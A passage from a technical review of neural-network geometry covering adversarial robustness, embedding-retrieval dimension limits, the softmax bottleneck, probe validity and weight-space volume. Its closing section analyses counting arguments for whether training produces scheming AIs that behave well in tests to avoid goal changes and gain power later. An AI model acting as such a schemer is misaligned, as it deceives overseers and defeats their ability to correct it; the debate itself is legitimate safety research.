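Stevinson and colleagues report that accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50% to 77% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. They conclude that reduced capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. But the figures also suggest that overlap between these class directions isn't what limits robustness, though weaker attacks might have revealed a benefit from reducing the overlap.

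An overlap of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 of a regular simplex, which separates ten classes as widely as possible. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied networks that had reached this arrangement. Standard attacks still reduced normally trained networks to 0% accuracy, and attacks aimed at a chosen class moved an image's activation almost exactly to that class's corner of the simplex. Adversarially trained networks also formed simplices but resisted the attacks.

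The arrangement of classes in the last layer therefore doesn't determine whether a network is fragile, but overlap in earlier layers could still matter. Su and colleagues found that assigning attacked images to the nearest class average worked fairly well in early layers and failed in later ones, which means that much of the damage appears as the image passes through the layers. Interference that builds up across layers would produce this pattern, but so would any steep function in those layers.

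### Fragility without a shortage of dimensions

Networks can be fragile even when they have room to keep every feature separate. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei and colleagues, 2023) proves that training on clustered data can produce a fragile network even when the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can make each hidden unit respond to an average of several cluster centres. A lack of dimensions doesn't force this mixing of features, and more detailed supervision can make the network more robust.

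Defending the hypothesis by counting every pixel as a feature would make overlap useless for predicting which networks are fragile. Any classifier that combines thousands of pixels into a few scores would then have overlapping features, including robust classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether reducing overlap at fixed capacity makes a network more robust. There may be little average overlap to remove in such a test. The dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues measured had at most about 20% more squared interference than the minimum for their size, so a large reduction at the same width would require dropping features.

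Researchers could instead keep the features and change which ones overlap. In Gorton and Lewis's toy model, vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed opposite pairs, even though superposition increased overall. No one has made a comparable change in a trained image network.

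## When does the number of dimensions alone rule out a behaviour?

Some behaviours are impossible in a space with too few dimensions, whatever the data, but trained models rarely reach these limits. Search models fail a test that could be passed with only a handful of dimensions, and few language models have tokens that their output layer can never rank first. For linear probes, the dimension count can show that a perfect fit to the training data is too easy to mean anything.

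### Which sets of documents can a search return?

Many search systems use an embedding model, a network that turns each query and document into a vector. The system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions such a system needs to return every set of documents someone might want.

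A relevance matrix has a row for each query and a column for each document, with a plus where the document is relevant and a minus where it isn't. If the query and document vectors have d dimensions, the matrix of their scores has rank at most d. The sign-rank of a relevance matrix is the lowest rank of any score matrix with the same signs. Weller and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign-rank or one less than the sign-rank.

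Suppose there are four documents and four queries, and each document answers one query. Written with 1 and −1, the relevance matrix has rank 4. But these scores have the same signs and a rank of only 3:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Query 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Query 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Query 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

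These scores come from placing the documents at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), giving each query the same vector as its document, and subtracting 0.5 from every inner product. No rank-2 matrix has these signs, so the sign-rank is 3. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking, so two dimensions are enough for the search.

Two dimensions would also be enough for a million documents spaced evenly around a circle, but the right document would score only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ higher than its neighbours, a difference too small to resolve in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

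Sign-rank is NP-hard to compute (*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, 2025), but it has a simple upper bound. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction by Alon and others to show that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if no query has more than k relevant documents.

1. Number the documents, and give document j the vector (1, j, j², …, j^(2k)).
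2. Read along a query's row of the relevance matrix. It has at most k pluses, so the sign changes at most 2k times.
3. Choose a polynomial of degree at most 2k that crosses zero exactly where the sign changes.
4. Use the polynomial's coefficients as the query's vector. The score of document j is then the polynomial's value at j, which has the right sign.

The first coordinate is the same for every document and doesn't affect the ranking, so 2k dimensions are enough. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound with a related construction. Four-dimensional embeddings can therefore retrieve any pair of documents from a collection of any size, if the arithmetic is precise enough.

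### What if the scores must differ clearly?

Weller and colleagues relied on sign-rank in the first version of their paper. Their current theorem requires a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, with all vectors of length 1. If a search over n documents must be able to return every set of k, then

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The gap forces the queries for any two different sets to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and the volume of the space limits how many fit.

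With a gap of 0.2, returning every pair from a billion documents takes at least 17 dimensions. Wang and colleagues show that for sets of k documents, the gap can't exceed about 1/√k when the collection is much larger than k. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents, regardless of the number of dimensions. That rules out returning every set of 1,000 from 10 million documents, even though the formula gives 4,257 dimensions for this case, slightly more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in research.

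Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, found that a gap close to the maximum requires on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions, compared with k²·log n for the linear readouts discussed earlier. Their proof uses the fact that a query with a given gap exists exactly when certain weighted averages of the document vectors, with the irrelevant ones reversed, are long enough. Averages of on the order of k vectors approximate all the others, so a random projection to fewer dimensions only has to preserve the lengths of these smaller averages.

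For sets of 1,000 from 10 million documents, the bound is an unknown constant times k·ln(n/k), which is about 9,200. A system that had to return every such set with a clear gap could therefore be limited by its number of dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that some relevance matrices require exponentially many dimensions even without a gap. By the 2k bound, some queries in those matrices must have exponentially many relevant documents.

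Real tests require far fewer sets. A score matrix with one row for each of N queries has rank at most N, so N dimensions are always enough.

### Does the limit explain the failures on LIMIT?

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit experimentally. They adjusted the query and document vectors directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents was retrievable or the optimization failed. They fitted a cubic curve to the largest number of documents that worked at each dimension. Extrapolating the curve far beyond the small cases they tested gives limits of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

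These figures depend on the optimization method. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss computed separately for each query–document pair, the optimization succeeded in close to 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Wang and colleagues set each query's vector to the average of its two documents' vectors and optimized only the document vectors. This gave the optimizer less freedom, yet it handled more documents than the cubic curve allows.

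To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from the same group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs. The best embedding models found fewer than 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results.

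The models also did poorly when Weller and colleagues kept only those 46 profiles. Even the best model found fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. Weller and colleagues had fitted this version into 12 dimensions by direct optimization, and the models had up to 4,096. They acknowledge that the failure suggests weaknesses other than too few dimensions.

For the full dataset, a simple solution clearly separates the scores of correct profiles from the rest. The profiles draw on 1,850 different things to like, and several of the models have enough dimensions to give each thing its own perpendicular direction. If a profile's vector were the sum of the directions for its 48 likes, scaled to length 1, correct profiles would score 0.14 and all others 0.

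Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept a model's document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good vector for each query. They then compared these vectors with the query vectors the model produced. The table also includes BM25, which matches words, and ModernColBERT, which uses a separate vector for each word or word fragment.

| Test | Method | Correct profiles in the top two |
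|---|---|---|
| 46 profiles | E5-Mistral, 4,096 dimensions | 29.5% |
| 46 profiles | BM25 | 97.8% |
| 50,000 profiles | Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 2,560 dimensions | 1.5% |
| 50,000 profiles | Same model after training on other LIMIT queries | 6.8% |
| 50,000 profiles | Same model's documents before that training, with calculated query vectors | 100% |
| 50,000 profiles | ModernColBERT after training on other LIMIT queries | 99.8% |

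Perfect results were therefore possible with these document vectors, but the model failed to produce the right query vectors. Even the 6.8% after training is close to the 4.3% that a model would get by guessing two of the 46 profiles that are correct for at least one query.

Researchers disagree about whether unfamiliar data causes the failure. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other things to like, and it still ranked only 2.8% of the correct profiles in its top ten. They concluded that unfamiliarity wasn't the cause. Archish S and colleagues trained a different model on some of the LIMIT queries and tested it on the rest, and the share in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%. But part of this gain probably came from learning which 46 profiles are ever correct. Ranking those first in random order would put 22% of the correct profiles in the top ten and all of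 them in the top 50, where the trained model also ranked them all. On a version of LIMIT with new things to like, the trained model ranked none of the correct profiles in its top 100.

The calculated query vectors contradict *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey that treats the failures on LIMIT as evidence for the dimension limit. The pattern isn't specific to LIMIT. Wikum and colleagues tested 20 datasets and found that fixed document vectors usually allowed at least 95% of the relevant documents to rank at the top. The clearest exception was a collection of COVID-19 papers with about 490 relevant documents per query, where 49% could rank at the top with 768 dimensions and 74% with 2,560. Even there, the collection has only 50 queries, so 50 dimensions would be enough for a suitable arrangement of the documents, and the number of dimensions isn't the obstacle.

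### Are there words that a language model can't produce?

A language model's output layer has the same geometry as a search. Tokens (words or word fragments) take the place of documents, and the last hidden layer's activation that of the query. Each token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its vector with that activation. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

If the activation has d dimensions, the logits for all possible texts lie in a space of at most d dimensions, even though there is one logit per token. Zhilin Yang and colleagues called this the softmax bottleneck in 2017. For example, suppose d = 1 and there are three tokens. If one text makes token A twice as likely as token C and token B four times as likely as C, then any text that makes A four times as likely as C must make B 16 times as likely as C. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions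 and 50,257 tokens, 768 independent probability ratios of this kind determine the other 49,488.

The rank limit is exact enough that Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the hidden width of deployed OpenAI models from their outputs.

The bottleneck restricts exact probabilities much more than it restricts which token is most likely. Without bias terms, a token can never have the single highest logit if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, because its logit is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the largest of them. For example, with d = 1 and token vectors of −1, 0 and 1, the middle token never has the single highest logit.

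Two dimensions are enough to avoid this, because when the token vectors lie on a circle, each token can get the highest score. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) therefore argues that the bottleneck is more than a limit on what models can express, and examines its effect on training, where the error signal for tens of thousands of tokens has to pass back through the same d dimensions.

Trained models don't have to arrange their tokens on a circle, so whether some tokens are unreachable has to be measured. Demeter and others (2020) found unreachable tokens in small language models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found them in 13 of the 150 public language and translation models they checked. The unreachable tokens were very rare ones, and the researchers think they are unlikely to affect quality.

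Tokens with random vectors would also rarely be unreachable at ordinary widths, for the same reason that new Gaussian points almost never fall inside the convex hull of a training set. With 50,000 Gaussian token vectors, unreachable tokens would become common only at widths of around 20 or less.

### When does a perfect linear probe mean nothing?

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether a layer represents some property, such as whether a sentence is true. Thomas Cover calculated in 1965 how often such a classifier can fit labels that have nothing to do with the data. For n points in general position in d dimensions, the number of ways to divide them with a flat cut through the origin is

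2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

General position means that no d or fewer of the points are linearly dependent. If n is at most d, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every possible labelling is separable. A probe can therefore fit any labels on 4,000 such points in 4,096 dimensions, including coin flips. Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that a probe can fit:

| Points in 4,096 dimensions | Share of labellings that a linear probe can fit |
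|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁷³ |

A perfect fit to 10,000 points would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, while a perfect fit to 4,000 is no evidence at all. The query vectors calculated for LIMIT need the same caution because Wikum and colleagues fitted them to known answers. They show what the document vectors allow, but not that any model could learn to find those query vectors.

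Testing the probe on new examples removes this problem. If the labels were coin flips, a probe that fitted 4,000 of them perfectly would still get about half of the new ones right. On 1,000 new examples, its accuracy would rarely exceed 55%.

But a probe can also do well on new examples by memorizing something simpler than the property of interest. For example, it could learn the usual part of speech of each common word, and most of those words would appear again in the test sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained to predict a random label that stays the same wherever a word occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, its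 selectivity is only 5 points, and memorizing words could explain most of its success. For parts of speech, the paper found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy.

But low selectivity doesn't show that the property is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the activations, and the random labels are easier to learn when the model represents each word distinctly.

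The control also has to preserve any shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will recover the right answer from a given point in its written reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could make this prediction by detecting how far along the reasoning is. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only clue. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, their average advantage was about 0.28 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

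*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an even clearer difference between probes trained on real labels and those trained on shuffled ones. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, accuracy was at least 99.97% with real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled labels. The activations clearly contained the answer, although a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses it.

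## Does the volume of possible networks predict which one training finds?

Volume only partly predicts which network training finds. Networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data predict new data far better than a count of possible functions would suggest. With small training sets, however, gradient descent finds clearly better networks than random sampling does. Arguments that count solutions without measuring their volume predict very little.

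Each point in the space is now a complete set of network weights.

### Are bad stopping points mostly saddles?

Gradient descent stalls at critical points, where the loss has no slope. The loss curves upward in every direction at a local minimum, but at a saddle point it curves downward in at least one direction, so a small move that way reduces it. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that in high dimensions, nearly all critical points with a high loss are saddles.

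The intuition comes from counting the signs of curvatures. Suppose the curvature in each of N perpendicular directions is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. All N are then positive with probability 2^(−N), or about 10⁻³⁰ for N = 100. If the curvatures are instead the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix, they aren't independent, and the probability that all are positive is even lower. Dean and Majumdar (2006) calculated that it falls like e^(−0.27N²).

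But even when few critical points are minima, gradient descent can end at a bad one. Suppose the loss is a sum of 1,000 terms, each depending on a different weight, and each term has a deep valley and an equally wide shallow one, with a hill between them. Two of the three critical points of each term are minima, so only about (2/3)¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10¹⁷⁶, of the critical points of the whole loss are minima. Gradient descent from a random start still ends at a minimum with about half the weights in their shallow valleys.

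Dauphin and colleagues therefore relied on a stronger result by Bray and Dean (2007) about random Gaussian functions. In these functions, the curvatures at a critical point shift downward together as the loss rises, so a larger share of directions curve downward at higher loss. As a result, nearly all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

A network's loss isn't a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as well as minima. The share of downward directions at these points rose with the loss, as predicted. But the curvatures didn't follow the predicted distribution, and many were near zero. Gradient descent is slow in flat regions, which can make a saddle look like a minimum.

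This supports the general pattern in small networks, but bad minima exist in networks of any size. If every unit in one layer of a ReLU network has an input well below zero for all training examples, the layer outputs zero and the network gives the same output for every example. Small changes to the weights can't turn the units back on, so once the output biases reach their best values, gradient descent can't reduce the training loss any further. Ordinary starting weights avoid this region, so the starting point matters as well as the proportions of minima and saddles.

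### Counting functions and measuring volume

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 MNIST images, then tested it on 100 others. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label the test images, and a large enough network can produce any of them while still classifying every training image correctly. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. If training picked a labelling at random, the network would do no better than guessing.

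Training sets a network's weights, however, and some functions take up far more of the weight space than others. A proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) shows how this can happen. Suppose a small network with w units per layer gives the right answers, and we draw the weights of a larger network at random, with W units in each of D layers. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

1. The large network computes the same function if w units in each layer copy the small network and ignore all the other units. This fixes about wW weights per layer and leaves the rest free. A random draw therefore computes the function with probability at least about Q^(−wWD).
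2. A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits n independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). So networks at least this bad that still fit the data take up less than e^(−εn) of the space.
3. Once εn is well above wWD·ln Q, networks that copy the small one far outweigh these bad ones.

A random network that fits the data therefore has an error rate of at most about wWD·ln Q/n. Counting all the weights would give a bound of W²D·ln Q/n. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the result to continuous weights, which only need to be close enough to the small network's values.

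The guarantee is too weak to predict the accuracy of real networks. For three-layer networks with w = 10 and W = 1,000, wWD is 30,000. With 784-pixel inputs, weights between −1 and 1, and a permitted error of 0.1, the logarithmic factor in the theorem can be as high as 76. The bound then requires more than two million examples, even if its remaining constant is only 1. Madhow and Wang also allow a share ε of the training labels to be wrong, but their bound on the error rate is then of order Wε. With W = 1,000, that bound guarantees nothing once about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

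### Do random draws match training?

Mingard and colleagues compared a million training runs with a million draws from an approximate distribution of random networks that fit the training data. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. On average, the random draws mislabelled 1.61% of test images and the trained networks 1.88%. The probabilities that the two methods gave to a particular labelling of the test images were usually within a factor of ten of each other, and a few tens of labellings made up 90% of each method's results.

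This agreement is less surprising than the 10³⁰ possible labellings make it seem. Suppose every network classifies 95 of the test images correctly and misclassifies each of the other five 38% of the time, independently. The average error rate is then 1.9%, and only 32 labellings ever occur. Any two methods that often misclassified the same five images would agree closely. The accuracy of the random draws is better evidence that volume favours good solutions, as long as the approximation holds for networks of finite width.

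Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, sampled networks by "guess and check", redrawing all the weights at random until a network classified every training image correctly. According to their slides, the network had more than 10,000 weights, and the task had two classes and at most 32 training images. Larger sets quickly become impractical, since coin flips would match 32 labels only once in about four billion tries. They found that these random networks were about as accurate as trained ones with a similar loss, after rescaling the weights. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among networks that fit the data, those that generalize well take up much more of the space of possible weights.

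Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match between random and trained networks depended on poor training. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. As soon as such a network fits the data, its scores are so large that the loss is nearly zero and training almost stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, trained networks reached 83.6% accuracy from these starting weights, and random ones 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The random networks didn't improve, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change a network's answers.

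Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fit the data, and accuracy improved in almost every case. So for these small training sets, the best solutions must occupy a small share of the volume, but gradient descent still finds them.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied larger training sets, using networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. They ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, instead of guessing weights. They steered the walk away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. How strongly they had to steer it away from each combination to make all visits equally frequent shows how many weight settings have that combination. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

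The table gives their results for the smallest of three networks. The value for random networks is the most common test accuracy among those that fit all the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
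| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

The accuracy gap generally shrank as the training set grew, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume matters more when there is more data. But a gap in percentage points also shrinks when both methods make fewer errors. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones when the training set had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when it had 600. The ratio fell only on Fashion-MNIST. The other two networks showed the same contrast between the datasets when every training step used all the training images.

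Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used still larger training sets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They found that the most common networks with a low training loss did at least as well as trained ones on four tasks, though the advantage was smaller in wide networks. They estimated volumes with a simulation method from molecular physics, which could explain part of the disagreement with the guess-and-check results.

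How width and depth affect random networks is also unsettled. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width didn't help and extra depth hurt. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, random solutions get worse with width and better with depth.

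Volume may still explain why training on a small dataset doesn't find the solution that training on a large one would. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalized much better after training on 400 images than on smaller sets. The weights it learned from the 400 images could also fit a small subset of them, but training on small sets didn't find such good weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) discusses the volume hypothesis's explanation that other solutions have more volume when there is less data to rule them out.

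### How much volume surrounds a trained network?

Sampling whole networks is impossible for models with millions of weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimated the volume around one trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They picked a random direction u and measured the distance r(u) they could move the weights before the network's predictions changed by more than a small amount. In n dimensions,

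volume = (volume of the unit ball) × (average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions)

To turn this into a probability, they weighted each point by the chance of drawing it as a starting network.

Rare directions with a large r(u) dominate the average, and a sample almost never includes them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100. Nearly every random direction gives a distance of about 1.4, but the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, so the estimate is too small by a factor of roughly 10⁸⁵⁰.

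Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps the gradient records needed to find such directions. The method has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of overestimating the volume a thousandfold, so when two estimates differ greatly, the larger one is usually more accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a randomly drawn network would behave like the trained model is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one. Either the estimated volume is still much too small or many trained weights lie far outside the usual range of starting weights. The estimate is also for matching this particular model's behaviour, not for drawing a good language model,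 since many other networks could be equally good.

Comparisons between networks are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one of which they also trained to fail on a separate set of images while still fitting its training data. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller estimated volume than the normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Early in training, however, it had the larger volume because it had learned less. Volume also shrank steadily as Pythia learned, so a large volume suggests good generalization only among networks that fit the data about equally well.

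The experiment shows that a network that generalizes poorly can have a small volume. It does not show that volume caused training to find the better network, because the researchers had changed the training objective to produce the worse one. A direct test would compare a region's volume with how often ordinary training ends there. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not find networks strictly in proportion to their volume, and they favour a weaker version of the claim that compares whole low-loss regions.

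### Training in a random slice of weight space

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) tests how many directions training needs. If a network has D weights and starts at θ₀, the method sets

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers, where d is much smaller than D. Training adjusts only z. The smallest d that reaches a chosen performance, usually 90% of what normal training achieves, is the measured intrinsic dimension of the task. This dimension is a property of the weights and the task, unlike the intrinsic dimension of the data.

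About 750 dimensions were enough for a network with 199,210 weights on MNIST. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with hundreds of millions of weights, to recognize paraphrases and reached 90% of normal performance by adjusting 200 numbers. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks with 480 weights that solve physics equations reached their normal loss in 10 random dimensions.

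Fort and colleagues' reasoning about slices through image space applies here too. If a random 750-dimensional slice regularly contains good solutions, those solutions must extend in nearly all directions, at least roughly, so they can't be isolated points.

Good solutions can still fill almost none of the volume. Suppose a solution requires each of 750 coordinates to lie within a given hundredth of its range and leaves the others free. A random draw succeeds with probability 10^(−1,500), but a typical 750-dimensional slice contains a solution, and gradient descent can search for it there. Success in random slices therefore shows that training can reach solutions easily, but not that a typical network is good.

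Slices chosen using information from training work better than random ones. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) used directions from an ordinary training run and reached almost normal accuracy with about a tenth as many dimensions as random slices needed. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) compares random slices with pruning, which removes small weights. After further training, the pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable numbers than the random slices. According to the paper, the measured dimension also depends on the training algorithm and on how low a loss counts as success. A slice can contain a solution that gradient descent fails to find.

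### Do counting arguments predict scheming?

AI safety researchers have used a similar argument about the goals an advanced AI might acquire, which Joe Carlsmith set out in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A scheming AI behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to perform well in training, since this might keep developers from changing the goal before the AI could act on it. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to perform equally well, such as completing the tasks it is given. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

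Carlsmith relied more on a looser version of the counting argument, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless something about training prevents it. The online post *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general argument with a similar condition: the larger group is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that, by the same reasoning, networks should almost always overfit. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that every goal is equally likely, because the answer then depends on how one divides up the goals. With one honest goal and 1,000 scheming ones, the chance of scheming is 99.9% if every goal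 is equally likely, but 50% if the two kinds of goal are equally likely.

One reply is that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent decades learning to prevent overfitting, whereas they have no comparable experience preventing scheming. This is a reasonable objection, but Pakman and colleagues found that random networks that fit only 30 images classified 28.5% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the tendency to generalize therefore exists without a training algorithm, although people did design the networks for images.

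A better reply accepts that counting goals is a mistake and instead compares how much of weight space different kinds of network occupy. This argument doesn't predict overfitting, because simple functions can occupy most of the volume, but it leaves open whether schemers or honest AIs occupy more. Good test results can't settle this, since a successful schemer would also do well on the tests. Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting is therefore strong evidence against treating all goals as equally likely, but weak evidence that scheming is unlikely.

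Small differences in complexity could easily matter more than the number of goals. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a network's behaviour halves its volume. If each of 1,000 scheming goals needs 20 more bits than the honest one, together they have about a thousandth of its volume. If each needs 20 fewer, they have about a billion times its volume. Scheming might need more bits because the network also has to work out when to behave well, or fewer because the intended goal is complicated, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

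Training can produce an unintended goal that fits the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Many other goals would also have fitted the training levels, but the agent learned a simple one, and counting the alternatives wouldn't have predicted which goal it learned.
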